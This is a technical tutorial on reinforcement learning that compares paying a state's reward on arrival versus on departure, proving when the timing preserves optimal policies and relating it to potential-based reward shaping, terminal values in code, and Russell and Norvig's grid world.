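# When a reward is delivered: reward on entering a state versus on leaving it

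## Rewards, returns and three ways to time a payment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Whoever sets up the problem decides what earns a reward, and it is often natural to reward a situation, such as standing at the exit of a maze or holding a won position in chess. Such a situation is called a state. The agent can receive a state's reward either when it enters the state or when it takes its next action and leaves. Authors differ on which timing they use. The choice doesn't affect which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it can when runs come to an end.

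### A corridor with a goal

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and ends up in a next state s′. Together these three make up a transition. "Markov" means that the state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Sutton and Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning.

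A corridor has four cells in a row, A, B, C and D. The agent starts in A, and in A, B and C it can step right or wait. D is the goal, and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches it. D is therefore a terminal state, one in which the agent takes no action. Cells A, B and C each carry the number −1, and D carries 10. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. The policy "always step right" produces the run A, B, C, D. In general, a run is written s₀, s₁, ..., s_T, where T is the number of moves, so here T = 3.

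The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in one run, or the expected return if chance plays a part. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the first four rewards have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Discounting can represent impatience. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) gives another interpretation, in which the process has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping after every step. Adding up the rewards at full weight in that process gives the same expected total.

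One more term: the value function gives, for each state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows a given policy.

### Three payment rules

The corridor run has three transitions (A to B, B to C, C to D) and so three occasions for a reward. Leaving A and arriving in B are the same occasion, because the model does not distinguish a payment early in a step from one late in it. Puterman and Chan illustrate this with a stock-keeping problem with weekly decisions, where holding costs vary from day to day but the model records a single total for the week. The question of timing is therefore whether a transition carries the reward of the state the agent leaves or that of the state it enters.

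*Arrival reward* puts the next state's reward r(s′) on every transition that ends in s′. The return is

r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + ... + γᵀ⁻¹r(s_T).

The start state's number drops out, unless the agent is in that state again later.

*Departure reward* puts the current state's reward r(s) on the transition that begins when the agent acts in s. The return is

r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + ... + γᵀ⁻¹r(s_{T−1}).

Since the agent never acts in a terminal state, the terminal state pays nothing, whatever number it carries.

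*Departure reward with final payment* fills that gap. The agent collects departure rewards as before and also receives the terminal state's reward once, one step after arrival:

r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + ... + γᵀ⁻¹r(s_{T−1}) + γᵀr(s_T).

For the walk from A to D, the weight on each cell's number is as follows.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward | unpaid | 1 | γ | γ² | −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 |
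| Departure reward | 1 | γ | γ² | unpaid | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 |
| Departure reward with final payment | 1 | γ | γ² | γ³ | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58 |

Arrival reward gives the state that the agent occupies at time t a weight of γᵗ⁻¹, while the departure rules give it a weight of γᵗ. The goal's reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return under arrival reward, nothing under plain departure reward, and 7.29 under the other departure rule. Reaching the goal still helps under plain departure reward because it stops the negative rewards, whereas an agent that waits in A forever has a return of −10.

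The −1 on each cell is easy to confuse with a step cost, a fixed negative reward for each move. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, every stroke counts −1, including the one that puts the ball in the hole. In the corridor, a step cost of −1 applies to all three moves. Arrival reward applies −1 only twice, because the last transition gets the goal's 10 instead. Applying the step cost to all three moves and adding 10 on arrival gives 5.39, which matches none of the returns in the table.

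Russell and Norvig use the third rule in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook. Their agent moves on a 4×3 grid. Two squares are terminal, with rewards of +1 and −1, and every other square has a reward of −0.04. Russell and Norvig define the utility of a run as R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on, including the last state. With γ = 1, they note, an agent that reaches the +1 square after 10 steps has a total of 0.6. The ten ordinary squares contribute −0.4 and the terminal square contributes 1. Arrival reward would leave out the starting square and give 0.64, and plain departure reward would leave out the terminal square and give −0.4.

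The discounted case needs the same care with exponents. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) uses γ = 0.99 and weights a terminal reward of 1, reached in 15 steps, at 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. If 15 steps means 15 moves, that is the exponent of the final payment; arrival reward would use 0.99¹⁴, or 0.87. The difference is negligible here, but at γ = 0.5 one extra power of γ would halve the discounted reward.

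Operations research models often treat the final reward separately. In Puterman and Chan, a problem with a fixed end has a reward for each period and a terminal reward, or "scrap value", r_N(s), for finishing in state s. They number the decision points from 1, so the last period's reward has weight γᴺ⁻² and the scrap value has weight γᴺ⁻¹ (they write λ for γ). The corridor has N = 4, so the scrap value of D has weight γ³, as in the bottom row of the table.

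The payment rules also lead to different value functions. Sutton and Barto set the return after the final step to zero, so a terminal state always has the value 0 and any reward for ending there must be attached to the transition into it. Arrival reward fits this convention. Working backwards from the goal gives C the value 10, B the value −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and A the value −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Under the third rule a state's value includes its own reward, so D has the value 10, C has 8, B has 6.2 and A has 4.58. The values 10, 8 and 6.2 are the same as under arrival reward, but shifted one cell towards the goal. For the same reason, the terminal squares in Russell and Norvig's grid have utilities of +1 and −1, whereas under Sutton and Barto's convention they would be 0.

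### What the subscript does and does not settle

Some authors write the first reward of a run as R₀ and others as R₁. De Asis and Sutton (2024) trace both conventions through the literature in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton (1988) starts the return at time t with R_{t+1}, while Watkins (1989) and Mnih et al. (2015) start it with R_t. De Asis and Sutton call the difference "inconsequential" when time is discrete. Under either label, the rewards come at the same points in the agent's experience, and the first has weight γ⁰ = 1. In the corridor, the −1 for the move from A to B can be labelled R₀ or R₁ without changing the return.

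Sutton and Barto prefer R_{t+1} because the reward and the next state result from the same event. The subscript doesn't indicate whether a reward is given on arrival or on departure. *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes* (Thomas and Okal, 2015) proposes writing the reward as R_t, but lets its distribution depend on the current state, the action and the next state S_{t+1}, so R_t can be a reward for arriving in S_{t+1}.

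Sutton and Barto's own chapter contains the reverse case. One of their examples is a grid with a special cell from which every action earns 10 and moves the agent to another fixed cell. In their notation that 10 is an R_{t+1}, but the agent earns it by leaving the special cell, so it is a departure reward. The values they report confirm this. For an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the special cell is worth 8.8, which is the full 10 plus 0.9 times −1.3, the value of the cell where the agent lands. The University of Alberta's course notes on reinforcement learning theory avoid the subscript question by writing out the reward's arguments. Their return begins with the reward for taking action A₀ in state S₀, at weight 1, so the reader can see which state the reward belongs to.

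De Asis and Sutton consider a return in which discounting begins one step earlier, so the first reward has weight γ. When all steps have the same length, this change in the weights multiplies every return by γ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Replacing r(s) with r(s′), by contrast, changes which states' rewards enter the sum. In the corridor, it removes A's −1 and adds D's 10.

### Arriving and crossing in

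"The agent gets a reward for entering C" can mean that it gets the reward on every transition that ends in C, or only when it comes from another cell. Suppose that C now carries 2, the other cells carry 0, and the agent can also step left. An agent in B steps into C and then waits there forever. Each wait is a transition from C to C, so arrival reward gives the agent another 2 every time, and at γ = 0.9 the return is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. With a crossing prize of 2, which the agent earns only by coming into C from another cell, the same behaviour earns 2 just once. To earn the prize again, the agent has to step out and come back in. Shuttling between B and C gives a return of 2/(1 − 0.81), about 10.5, so with the crossing prize the agent does better by shuttling than by staying in C.

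Departure reward is like arrival reward here, since it also counts every step the agent spends in C. Russell and Norvig describe R(s) as the reward for "being in" s. In their grid, an agent that bumps into a wall stays in its square and receives that square's reward again. They observe that if one corner square had a reward of 0.1 and the other non-terminal squares 0.01, a policy of trying to stay in that corner would earn a higher average reward than one of staying elsewhere.

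No function of the next state alone can express the crossing prize. The transitions from B to C and from C to C end in the same state and have to pay different amounts. The prize needs a function that looks at both ends:

r(s, a, s′) = 2 if s′ = C and s ≠ C, and 0 otherwise.

This is a transition reward, which depends on s, a and s′. A state reward depends only on s, and a state-action reward depends on s and a. *Objectives*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), uses the state-action form. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) counts all three as Markov reward functions, unlike rewards that depend on the history of the run.

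For a terminal state the two readings give the same result, because the episode ends before the agent can wait there. They differ again when an ended episode is written as an endless one, usually by adding an absorbing state, which leads only to itself. Sutton and Barto draw a run with rewards +1, +1, +1 and then 0 forever. The third +1 is on the transition into the absorbing state, and the zeros are on its loop. These transitions have the same next state but different rewards, so the +1 is a crossing prize. If we made D an absorbing state and applied r(s′) = 10 literally, the agent would receive 10 on every turn of the loop, and the goal's contribution to the return would rise from 8.1 to 81.

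Thomas and Okal's definitions offer a way around this. They distinguish a terminal state from the terminal absorbing state that always follows it, with zero reward for the move between them and for the absorbing state's loop. D can then have a reward of 10 and the absorbing state a reward of 0, so arrival reward works as a plain function of the next state. Departure reward with final payment can pay D's 10 on the same extra move, but D is then not terminal in Thomas and Okal's sense, because their definition gives that move zero reward.

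Sutton and Barto let won and lost games end in the same terminal state, with different rewards for different outcomes. If the reward depended only on the state the agent reaches, it would be the same for a win and a loss. The designer therefore either puts the reward on the transition or gives each outcome its own terminal state, as Russell and Norvig do with their +1 and −1 squares.

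## Why timing is harmless in endless tasks and can matter when episodes end

In the corridor, the values under departure reward, with the final state's reward included, were the same as under arrival reward but shifted by one cell. A similar relation holds in every task. It explains why timing can't change the best policy in a task that never ends, and it shows which single term can change the best policy when a task does end.

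### Tasks that never end

Take one endless run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let *D* be its departure return and *A* its arrival return (the italics keep them apart from the corridor's cells A and D). If the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, both sums converge:

*D* = r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + ...

*A* = r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + ...

Multiplying *A* by γ produces every term of *D* except the first. Therefore

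*D* = r(s₀) + γ*A*.

Since this holds for each run, it also holds on average when chance plays a part. For an agent that starts in s and follows some policy, the two value functions satisfy

V_D(s) = r(s) + γV_A(s).

The same goes for action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards, and

Q_D(s, a) = r(s) + γQ_A(s, a).

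The agent's choice of action affects neither r(s) nor γ. As long as γ is greater than 0, the action with the highest Q_A also has the highest Q_D, and policies that tie under one timing tie under the other. The two timings therefore have the same optimal policies for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Timing changes only the size of the differences between policies. If one policy beats another by 1 under arrival reward, the difference is γ under departure reward.

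In the corridor variant where C has reward 2 and the other cells have 0, an agent that steps from B into C and stays there forever has an arrival return of 20 at γ = 0.9. The formula gives a departure return of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which matches the direct sum 0 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 + … = 18.

Even the shift by r(s) disappears when a policy is scored by the average value of all states, weighted by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) uses this common score. With a constant discount factor, the score equals the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. In the long run the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so both timings give the same average reward and the same score.

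### Discount factors of exactly 0 and 1

At γ = 0 the return is just the first reward. Under arrival reward that is r(s₁), so the agent should pick the action with the highest expected reward at the next state. Under departure reward it is r(s₀), which the agent receives whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. For example, an agent in B, next to the cell that carries 2, should step right under arrival reward but has no reason to prefer that step under departure reward. Any positive γ makes departure reward rank the actions as arrival reward does, but if γ is very small, a departure-reward learner has to detect very small differences in value between actions.

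At γ = 1 the total reward of an endless run usually grows without limit. If it doesn't, for instance because the agent ends up in an absorbing state with zero reward, *D* = r(s₀) + *A* still holds. When the total does grow without limit, it makes more sense to compare policies by their average reward per step, which *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls the gain. Over n steps the departure rewards run from r(s₀) to r(s_{n−1}) and the arrival rewards from r(s₁) to r(s_n). The two sums differ by r(s₀) − r(s_n), and this difference divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so every policy has the same gain under both timings.

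Gain doesn't depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time, so policies with equal gain can still differ in how much reward they collect early on. The bias measures the extra total reward an agent collects by starting in a particular state instead of a typical one. It is calculated by subtracting the gain g from every reward and adding up what remains. If that sum converges, the departure bias of s equals the arrival bias plus r(s) − g. Since r(s) − g is the same for all policies with equal gain, timing doesn't affect their ranking by bias either.

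### Episodes that end

In an episode, the last state's reward appears in the arrival return and has no counterpart in the departure return. For a run that ends at s_T,

γ*A* = γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + ... + γᵀr(s_T),

whereas *D* stops at γᵀ⁻¹r(s_{T−1}). This gives

*D* = r(s₀) + γ*A* − γᵀr(s_T).

For the walk along the corridor, the right-hand side is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 0.729 × 10 = −2.71, which matches the departure return in the earlier table.

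The first two terms do no harm, for the same reasons as before. The last one can, because the policy influences both where the episode ends and how long it takes. If the expected value of γᵀr(s_T) from a given start is the same under every policy, departure reward ranks the policies exactly as arrival reward does. That happens in several situations:

- All terminal states carry 0.
- Every episode lasts the same number of moves, and every state in which it can stop carries the same number.
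- γ is 1, all terminal states carry the same number, and every policy is certain to reach one of them.

When γ is below 1 and episodes vary in length, giving every terminal state the same reward isn't enough to make timing harmless. With γ = 0.9, departure reward omits a term of 7.29 from the return if the agent reaches a goal worth 10 in three moves, and about 5.31 if it takes six. This removes a reason to hurry, or a reason to delay if the goal's reward is negative.

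The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the corridor, the expected missing term is 7.29 for an agent that always steps right and 0 for one that waits in A forever, yet stepping right has the higher return under both timings. Under arrival reward, stepping right returns 6.2 and waiting returns −10, a lead of 16.2. Switching to departure reward multiplies that lead by 0.9, giving 14.58, and then subtracts the missing 7.29, which leaves a lead of 7.29. The ranking reverses only if the missing terms differ by more than the discounted lead, as in the next section's examples.

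The missing term's weight also shrinks as episodes get longer, unless γ = 1. After 100 moves it is about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.37 at γ = 0.99. Even a term with a small weight can still change which action is best, because a goal that far away also contributes little to *A*, and the difference in return between actions may be just as small. The effect is strongest one move before the end. If every action ends the episode, departure reward gives all of them the same return, even if one exit carries +1 and the other −1.

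Departure reward with final payment adds γᵀr(s_T) to *D*, which supplies the missing term and gives r(s₀) + γ*A*. For any positive γ, the same policy is therefore best under this rule and under arrival reward, regardless of how or when the episode ends.

### Timing as a case of reward shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early experimenters ran into this problem when they rewarded agents for being in an area but did not penalise them for leaving it, so agents could collect more reward by returning repeatedly. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition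 from s to s′. The agent therefore gains a state's potential, discounted by γ, when it enters the state and loses the full potential when it leaves.

Now start from departure reward and use the rewards themselves as the potential, so that Φ = r:

r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) = γr(s′).

The result is arrival reward multiplied by γ. Switching from departure to arrival reward is therefore the same as adding a particular shaping reward and then dividing everything by γ. Dividing by a positive γ doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the known results about shaping also apply to timing.

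Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Over a run of T steps, the added rewards cancel in pairs and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), and γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for value functions by showing that shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s), whatever the policy. Setting Φ = r gives γV_A(s) = V_D(s) − r(s), the relation derived above. The second proof also covers a random starting state, where the shift is the average potential of the starting states, which the policy still can't change.

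The guarantee holds for any transition probabilities, so it doesn't depend on knowing how the environment behaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that no other form of added transition reward has this property in general, apart from rescaling the original reward or adding a constant to it. Other additions are safe only under extra assumptions.

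Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate for each state and action, and corrects one entry after each step. Wiewiora (2003), as Bahrpeyma reports, showed that a Q-learner with shaping and a table of zeros makes the same corrections as a learner without shaping whose table starts at Φ(s). So a learner that receives γr(s′) and starts from zeros makes the same corrections as one that receives r(s) and starts from r(s). Given the same experience, their estimates for each state s always differ by exactly r(s), so they prefer the same actions. If both learners start from zeros, they can behave differently at first, even in an endless task. Bahrpeyma also warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

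The formula for endless tasks can hold even if the designer changes the states' rewards during training. If r_t(s) is the reward assigned to state s at time t, the formula holds when entering s₁ earns r₁(s₁), the value in force on arrival, because both returns then contain the same terms. If the agent instead earns r₀(s₁), the value in force when it set out, the terms no longer match. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved the corresponding result in shaping theory for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma warns that in programs that store old transitions and reuse them later, updating the potential of s′ but not that of s breaks the cancellation.

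### Grześ's two goals

Much of the early theory of shaping assumed endless tasks. Grześ worked out what happens when a run stops at a state s_N. If U is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

U_Φ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

He derives this by writing out the sum of all the terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, so these terms cancel. That leaves the first state with a minus sign and the last with a plus sign. If Φ = r and U is the departure return, this is the episode formula from the previous pages, rearranged.

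The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on what the agent does, and Grześ shows with a small example that it can make the agent prefer the wrong goal. From one state, action a₁ leads to goal g₁ with a reward of 0, and action a₂ leads to goal g₂ with a reward of 100, so g₂ is the better choice. The potentials are 0 for the starting state, 1000 for g₁ and 10 for g₂. With shaping, going to g₁ earns 1000γ and going to g₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers g₁ whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, g₁ earns 900 and g₂ earns 109.

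Grześ's second example is a two-move game for two players from Boutilier (1999). The first player's opening move takes the pair to state x₂ or x₃. From x₃ they always go to x₆, which is worth +9. From x₂ they go to x₄, worth +10, if their actions match, and to x₅, worth −10, if they don't. The original game has Nash equilibria that end in x₄ or x₆. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing policy alone. A sufficiently large potential on x₅, with 0 on every other state, creates a new equilibrium in which both players aim for x₅, despite its reward of −10.

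Timing also affects how to read these examples. Grześ writes the return as the sum of R(s₀) to R(s_{N−1}), which looks like departure reward. Read literally, this sum would include no reward for the states x₄, x₅ and x₆, because the game stops on reaching them. Every way of playing would then earn 0, so nothing would distinguish the original equilibria. The reward of 100 for reaching g₂ would disappear for the same reason. The examples work if R(s_i) stands for the reward of the whole transition, and Grześ defines rewards on transitions at the start of the paper. His formula holds under either reading, because the derivation leaves the original rewards unchanged.

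His remedy is to set Φ(s_N) to 0 wherever a run stops, even if a time limit cuts it off in an ordinary state. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue through it. If the potentials rise along the way to the goal, the agent collects positive shaping rewards and loses them on the last step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the requirement similarly. Shaping normally subtracts a state's potential on the next transition, but there is no next transition after a terminal state.

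Setting the goal's potential to 0 may not solve the designer's timing problem. In the corridor, with Φ = r everywhere else, it makes the last transition worth −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0. The total for the run is −1.71, which is the departure return without the starting cell's −1. Arrival reward now agrees with departure reward, but only because neither includes the goal's 10. Adding a final reward to the departure version also makes the two agree, but with the 10 included in both. The final reward is the right correction if the number on the goal is supposed to count. If that number is left over from a potential or has no meaning once the run is over, setting the goal's potential to 0 is the right correction.

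In his 2010 thesis, Grześ suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final transition. He explained in his 2017 paper that this only moves the problem back one state, since the leftover is then the potential of the state just before the goal. In the corridor with Φ = r, the agent would receive C's −1 twice, once on entering C and again on the last move.

#### When a non-zero potential is safe

Goals can sometimes have a nonzero potential. For undiscounted tasks in which the agent is sure to reach a goal, Grześ derives the leftover a second time with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The agent enters an ordinary state as often as it leaves it, so the potentials of those states cancel, apart from a constant for the start. The rest of the leftover is the sum of each goal's potential multiplied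 by the probability of ending there. Those probabilities add up to 1, so if all goals have the same potential C, the third situation in the list above, this sum is C under every policy and changes nothing. Bahrpeyma states the general requirement that the leftover must not depend on the agent's actions, and describes a terminal potential of zero as a standard way to meet it.

Authors disagree about who first dealt with the potential of the state that ends an episode. According to Grześ, Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined for transitions out of a goal, which is reasonable because the agent takes no actions there. For γ = 1, they also required the shaping rewards in goal states to be zero. But he says they did not consider the goal's own potential, which enters the shaping reward for the transition into the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward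 Shaping* (2023) credits Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper with a guarantee for episodes that end in an absorbing state with zero potential. Bahrpeyma agrees with Grześ and treats the terminal condition as Grześ's addition to the theorem.

Requiring zero shaping rewards inside the goal is not enough at γ = 1, as a goal that loops back to itself shows. Each turn of the loop adds γΦ(g) − Φ(g). At γ = 1 this is zero for any potential, so every potential meets the requirement, and the potential the agent gained on entering the goal stays in the total. When γ is below 1, each turn subtracts (1 − γ)Φ(g), and over an endless run the discounted sum of these subtractions exactly cancels the amount gained on entry. If the program stops the run at the goal, this cancellation does not happen.

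Some researchers deliberately keep the potential left over at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* considers a task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal. If every run must end at potential zero, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, even those that nearly reached it. The paper's method therefore keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee of an unchanged policy in the hope of faster learning.

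### The terminal value in a program

In software, this error usually comes down to a single line. Many learning programs estimate the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state. They move the estimate for s towards the target

r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward just received. When s′ is terminal, the usual target is r alone. As *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes, this amounts to assuming that a terminal state has the value 0, because the program can't learn a proper value for what comes after the end.

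This is Sutton and Barto's convention, which suits arrival reward. With departure reward, the move from C to D brings C's −1 instead of the goal's 10. The 10 would have to come through V(D), and the program has set V(D) to 0. The goal's reward disappears without any error message. Setting V(D) to r(D) = 10 restores it and gives the returns of departure reward with final payment. The opposite mistake is possible too: a program that uses arrival reward and also sets V(D) to 10 counts the goal twice. For the policy "always step right" at γ = 0.9, the four combinations give these values:

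| Reward for each move | V(D) | V(C) | V(B) | V(A) | Goal counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6.2 | once |
| Departure | 0 | −1 | −1.9 | −2.71 | never |
| Departure | 10 | 8 | 6.2 | 4.58 | once |
| Arrival | 10 | 19 | 16.1 | 13.49 | twice |

Wiewiora's result leads to the same correction. For the departure-reward learner to remain equivalent to the arrival-reward learner, its table must exceed the other's by r(s) in every state, including the terminal one. If the arrival-reward learner's terminal value is fixed at 0, the departure-reward learner's must be fixed at r(s_T).

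Some programs skip the special case for terminal states, since the estimator will return a number for V(s′) anyway. That doesn't fix departure reward, because the estimate for D is arbitrary unless the program trains it towards 10.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends adjusting the terminal value for a different reason. Its concern is that an agent that maximises the discounted return may not maximise the plain total. If rewards are positive, the paper suggests lowering the terminal value so that the agent stays away from the end; if they are negative, it suggests raising the value so that the agent finishes quickly. The case of a constant reward c per move makes the mechanism visible. With a terminal value v, an episode of T moves has the return

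c/(1 − γ) + γᵀ(v − c/(1 − γ)).

For c = −1 and γ = 0.9, the return of never finishing is c/(1 − γ) = −10. If v is above −10, shorter episodes are better, as they are under the undiscounted total. If v is below −10, longer episodes are better, so the discounted and undiscounted objectives rank episode lengths in opposite orders. In that paper the terminal value is a setting to tune. But under departure reward with meaningful numbers on the terminal states, r(s_T) is the only terminal value that reproduces the ranking of arrival reward in every task.

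### Ending an episode with a zero discount

White uses one formula for endless and episodic tasks by giving each transition its own discount γ(s, a, s′). An episode ends at a transition whose discount is 0. The agent then continues from a start state, but the rewards it earns from then on don't count towards the old return.

White's example is a chain of three states in which each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping right from s₃ ends the episode and returns the agent to s₁. The discount is 0 on that transition and 1 on all others. Each reward is weighted by the product of the discounts on earlier transitions only, so the 0 removes later rewards from the return but not the −1 for the final move.

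Under this scheme, write γ₁ for the discount on the first transition, γ₂ for the second and so on. The two returns become

*D* = r(s₀) + γ₁r(s₁) + γ₁γ₂r(s₂) + ...

*A* = r(s₁) + γ₁r(s₂) + γ₁γ₂r(s₃) + ...

Giving a state's reward on departure instead of arrival multiplies that reward by the discount on the transition into the state. If all discounts are equal, every reward is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the discount on the last transition is 0, the terminal state's reward is multiplied by 0 and no longer counts. Timing can also matter in endless tasks when steps have unequal lengths, because the discount then varies between transitions.

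The two reward timings become equivalent again if the zero discount moves one step later, along with the reward. In the corridor, the move from C to D then keeps its discount of 0.9, and the agent makes one more move, from D back to the start, with a discount of 0. On that extra move, the agent receives D's departure reward of 10, weighted by 0.729, as the episode's final reward. A designer who leaves out cell D and sends the agent straight from C to A has to put the 10 on that transition. A reward that depends only on the next state can't do this, because the next state is now A, which has a reward of −1.

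Setting the discount to 0 for a state instead of a transition causes its own errors. In White's chain, suppose every arrival in s₃ has a discount of 0. An agent that steps right from s₂ then expects a return of −1, although it must still make at least one more penalized move. If every arrival in s₁ has a discount of 0 instead, the return for the final move is correct, but stepping left from s₂ into s₁ also appears to end the task. White shows that a state-based discount can represent the task correctly if the designer adds an extra state for the ending.

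The mistake can change behaviour as well as values. In another of White's examples, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, with a penalty of 1 for nearly every step and small extra penalties for turning. White treats the pickup as the end of a subtask. When the discount is 0 on the pickup transition, the taxi collects and delivers the passenger with a total penalty of 8. A discount of 0.1 there lets the agent take some account of the drive that follows, and the total falls to 7.7. But when the discount of 0 is placed on the state "at the pickup point with the passenger aboard", the taxi never makes the delivery. Each return to the pickup point removes all later penalties from the agent's calculation, so the taxi drives away and comes back indefinitely.

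## Worked examples: when the best policy changes and when it does not

### One grid world, two editions

Russell and Norvig changed the timing of the rewards in their 4×3 grid between the third and fourth editions of *Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the grid a convenient test of how arrival reward relates to departure reward with final payment. In the third edition, the rewards of −0.04, +1 and −1 belong to the squares. In the fourth, they belong to moves. According to the new caption, quoted in Hahsler's programming notebook *MDP*, transitions into the terminal squares have rewards of +1 and −1, and all other transitions have −0.04. So the third edition uses departure reward with final payment, and the fourth uses arrival reward. The grid appears in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, which is chapter 17 in the third edition and chapter 16 in the Global Edition of the fourth.

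Squares have coordinates (column, row). The agent starts at (1,1), in the bottom left corner. The +1 is at (4,3), in the top right corner, and the −1 is just below it at (4,2). The square at (2,2) is a wall. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall or the edge stays where it is.

Some runs from the start square have these returns:

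| Run | γ | Third edition | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves, ending at +1 | 1 | −0.40 + 1 = 0.60 | −0.36 + 1 = 0.64 |
| 5 moves, ending at +1 | 1 | −0.20 + 1 = 0.80 | −0.16 + 1 = 0.84 |
| 4 moves, ending at −1 | 1 | −0.16 − 1 = −1.16 | −0.12 − 1 = −1.12 |
| 5 moves, ending at +1 | 0.9 | 0.427 | 0.519 |
| 4 moves, ending at −1 | 0.9 | −0.794 | −0.837 |

In every row, the third-edition return is −0.04 plus γ times the fourth-edition return. In the last row the third-edition return is higher, because the extra discounting shrinks the −1 penalty by more than the 0.04 subtracted for the start square.

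#### Why the best policy is the same

The same relation holds for the values of the squares under the best policy. Write r(s) for the number that belongs to square s, and U₃ and U₄ for the values in the two editions. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With the fourth edition's rewards it is

U₄(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γU₄(s′)],

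where the sum runs over all possible next squares and U₄ is 0 at the terminal squares. Define W(s) = r(s) + γU₄(s). The expression in square brackets is then W(s′), so

U₄(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

Multiplying both sides by γ and adding r(s) gives

W(s) = r(s) + γ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

This is the third edition's Bellman equation. W also has the right values at the terminal squares, +1 and −1. Russell and Norvig prove in *Making Complex Decisions* that the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so W must be U₃. For every ordinary square, therefore,

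U₃(s) = −0.04 + γU₄(s).

Their uniqueness proof doesn't cover γ = 1 without extra conditions. The relation still holds there, because it holds for each run that ends.

The proof also shows why the best actions are the same in both editions. In the third edition, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of the next square, Σ P(s′ | s, a) U₃(s′). Since W = U₃, the agent maximises the same quantity in the fourth edition. For example, the third edition's printed utilities give 0.7456 for going Up from the start square and 0.7107 for going Left. Hahsler's action values, calculated with the fourth edition's rewards, are 0.7453 and 0.7109. The differences come from rounding in the printed utilities.

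#### Checking the printed utilities

The third edition gives utilities for γ = 1, and Hahsler calculates values for the same γ with rewards on transitions. Subtracting 0.04 from his values should give the third edition's utilities.

| Square | Printed in the third edition | Hahsler's value | Hahsler's value − 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.705 | 0.7453 | 0.7053 |
| (2,1) | 0.655 | 0.6953 | 0.6553 |
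| (3,1) | 0.611 | 0.6514 | 0.6114 |
| (4,1) | 0.388 | 0.4279 | 0.3879 |
| (1,2) | 0.762 | 0.8016 | 0.7616 |
| (3,2) | 0.660 | 0.7003 | 0.6603 |
| (1,3) | 0.812 | 0.8516 | 0.8116 |
| (2,3) | 0.868 | 0.9078 | 0.8678 |
| (3,3) | 0.918 | 0.9578 | 0.9178 |

All nine agree to three decimal places.

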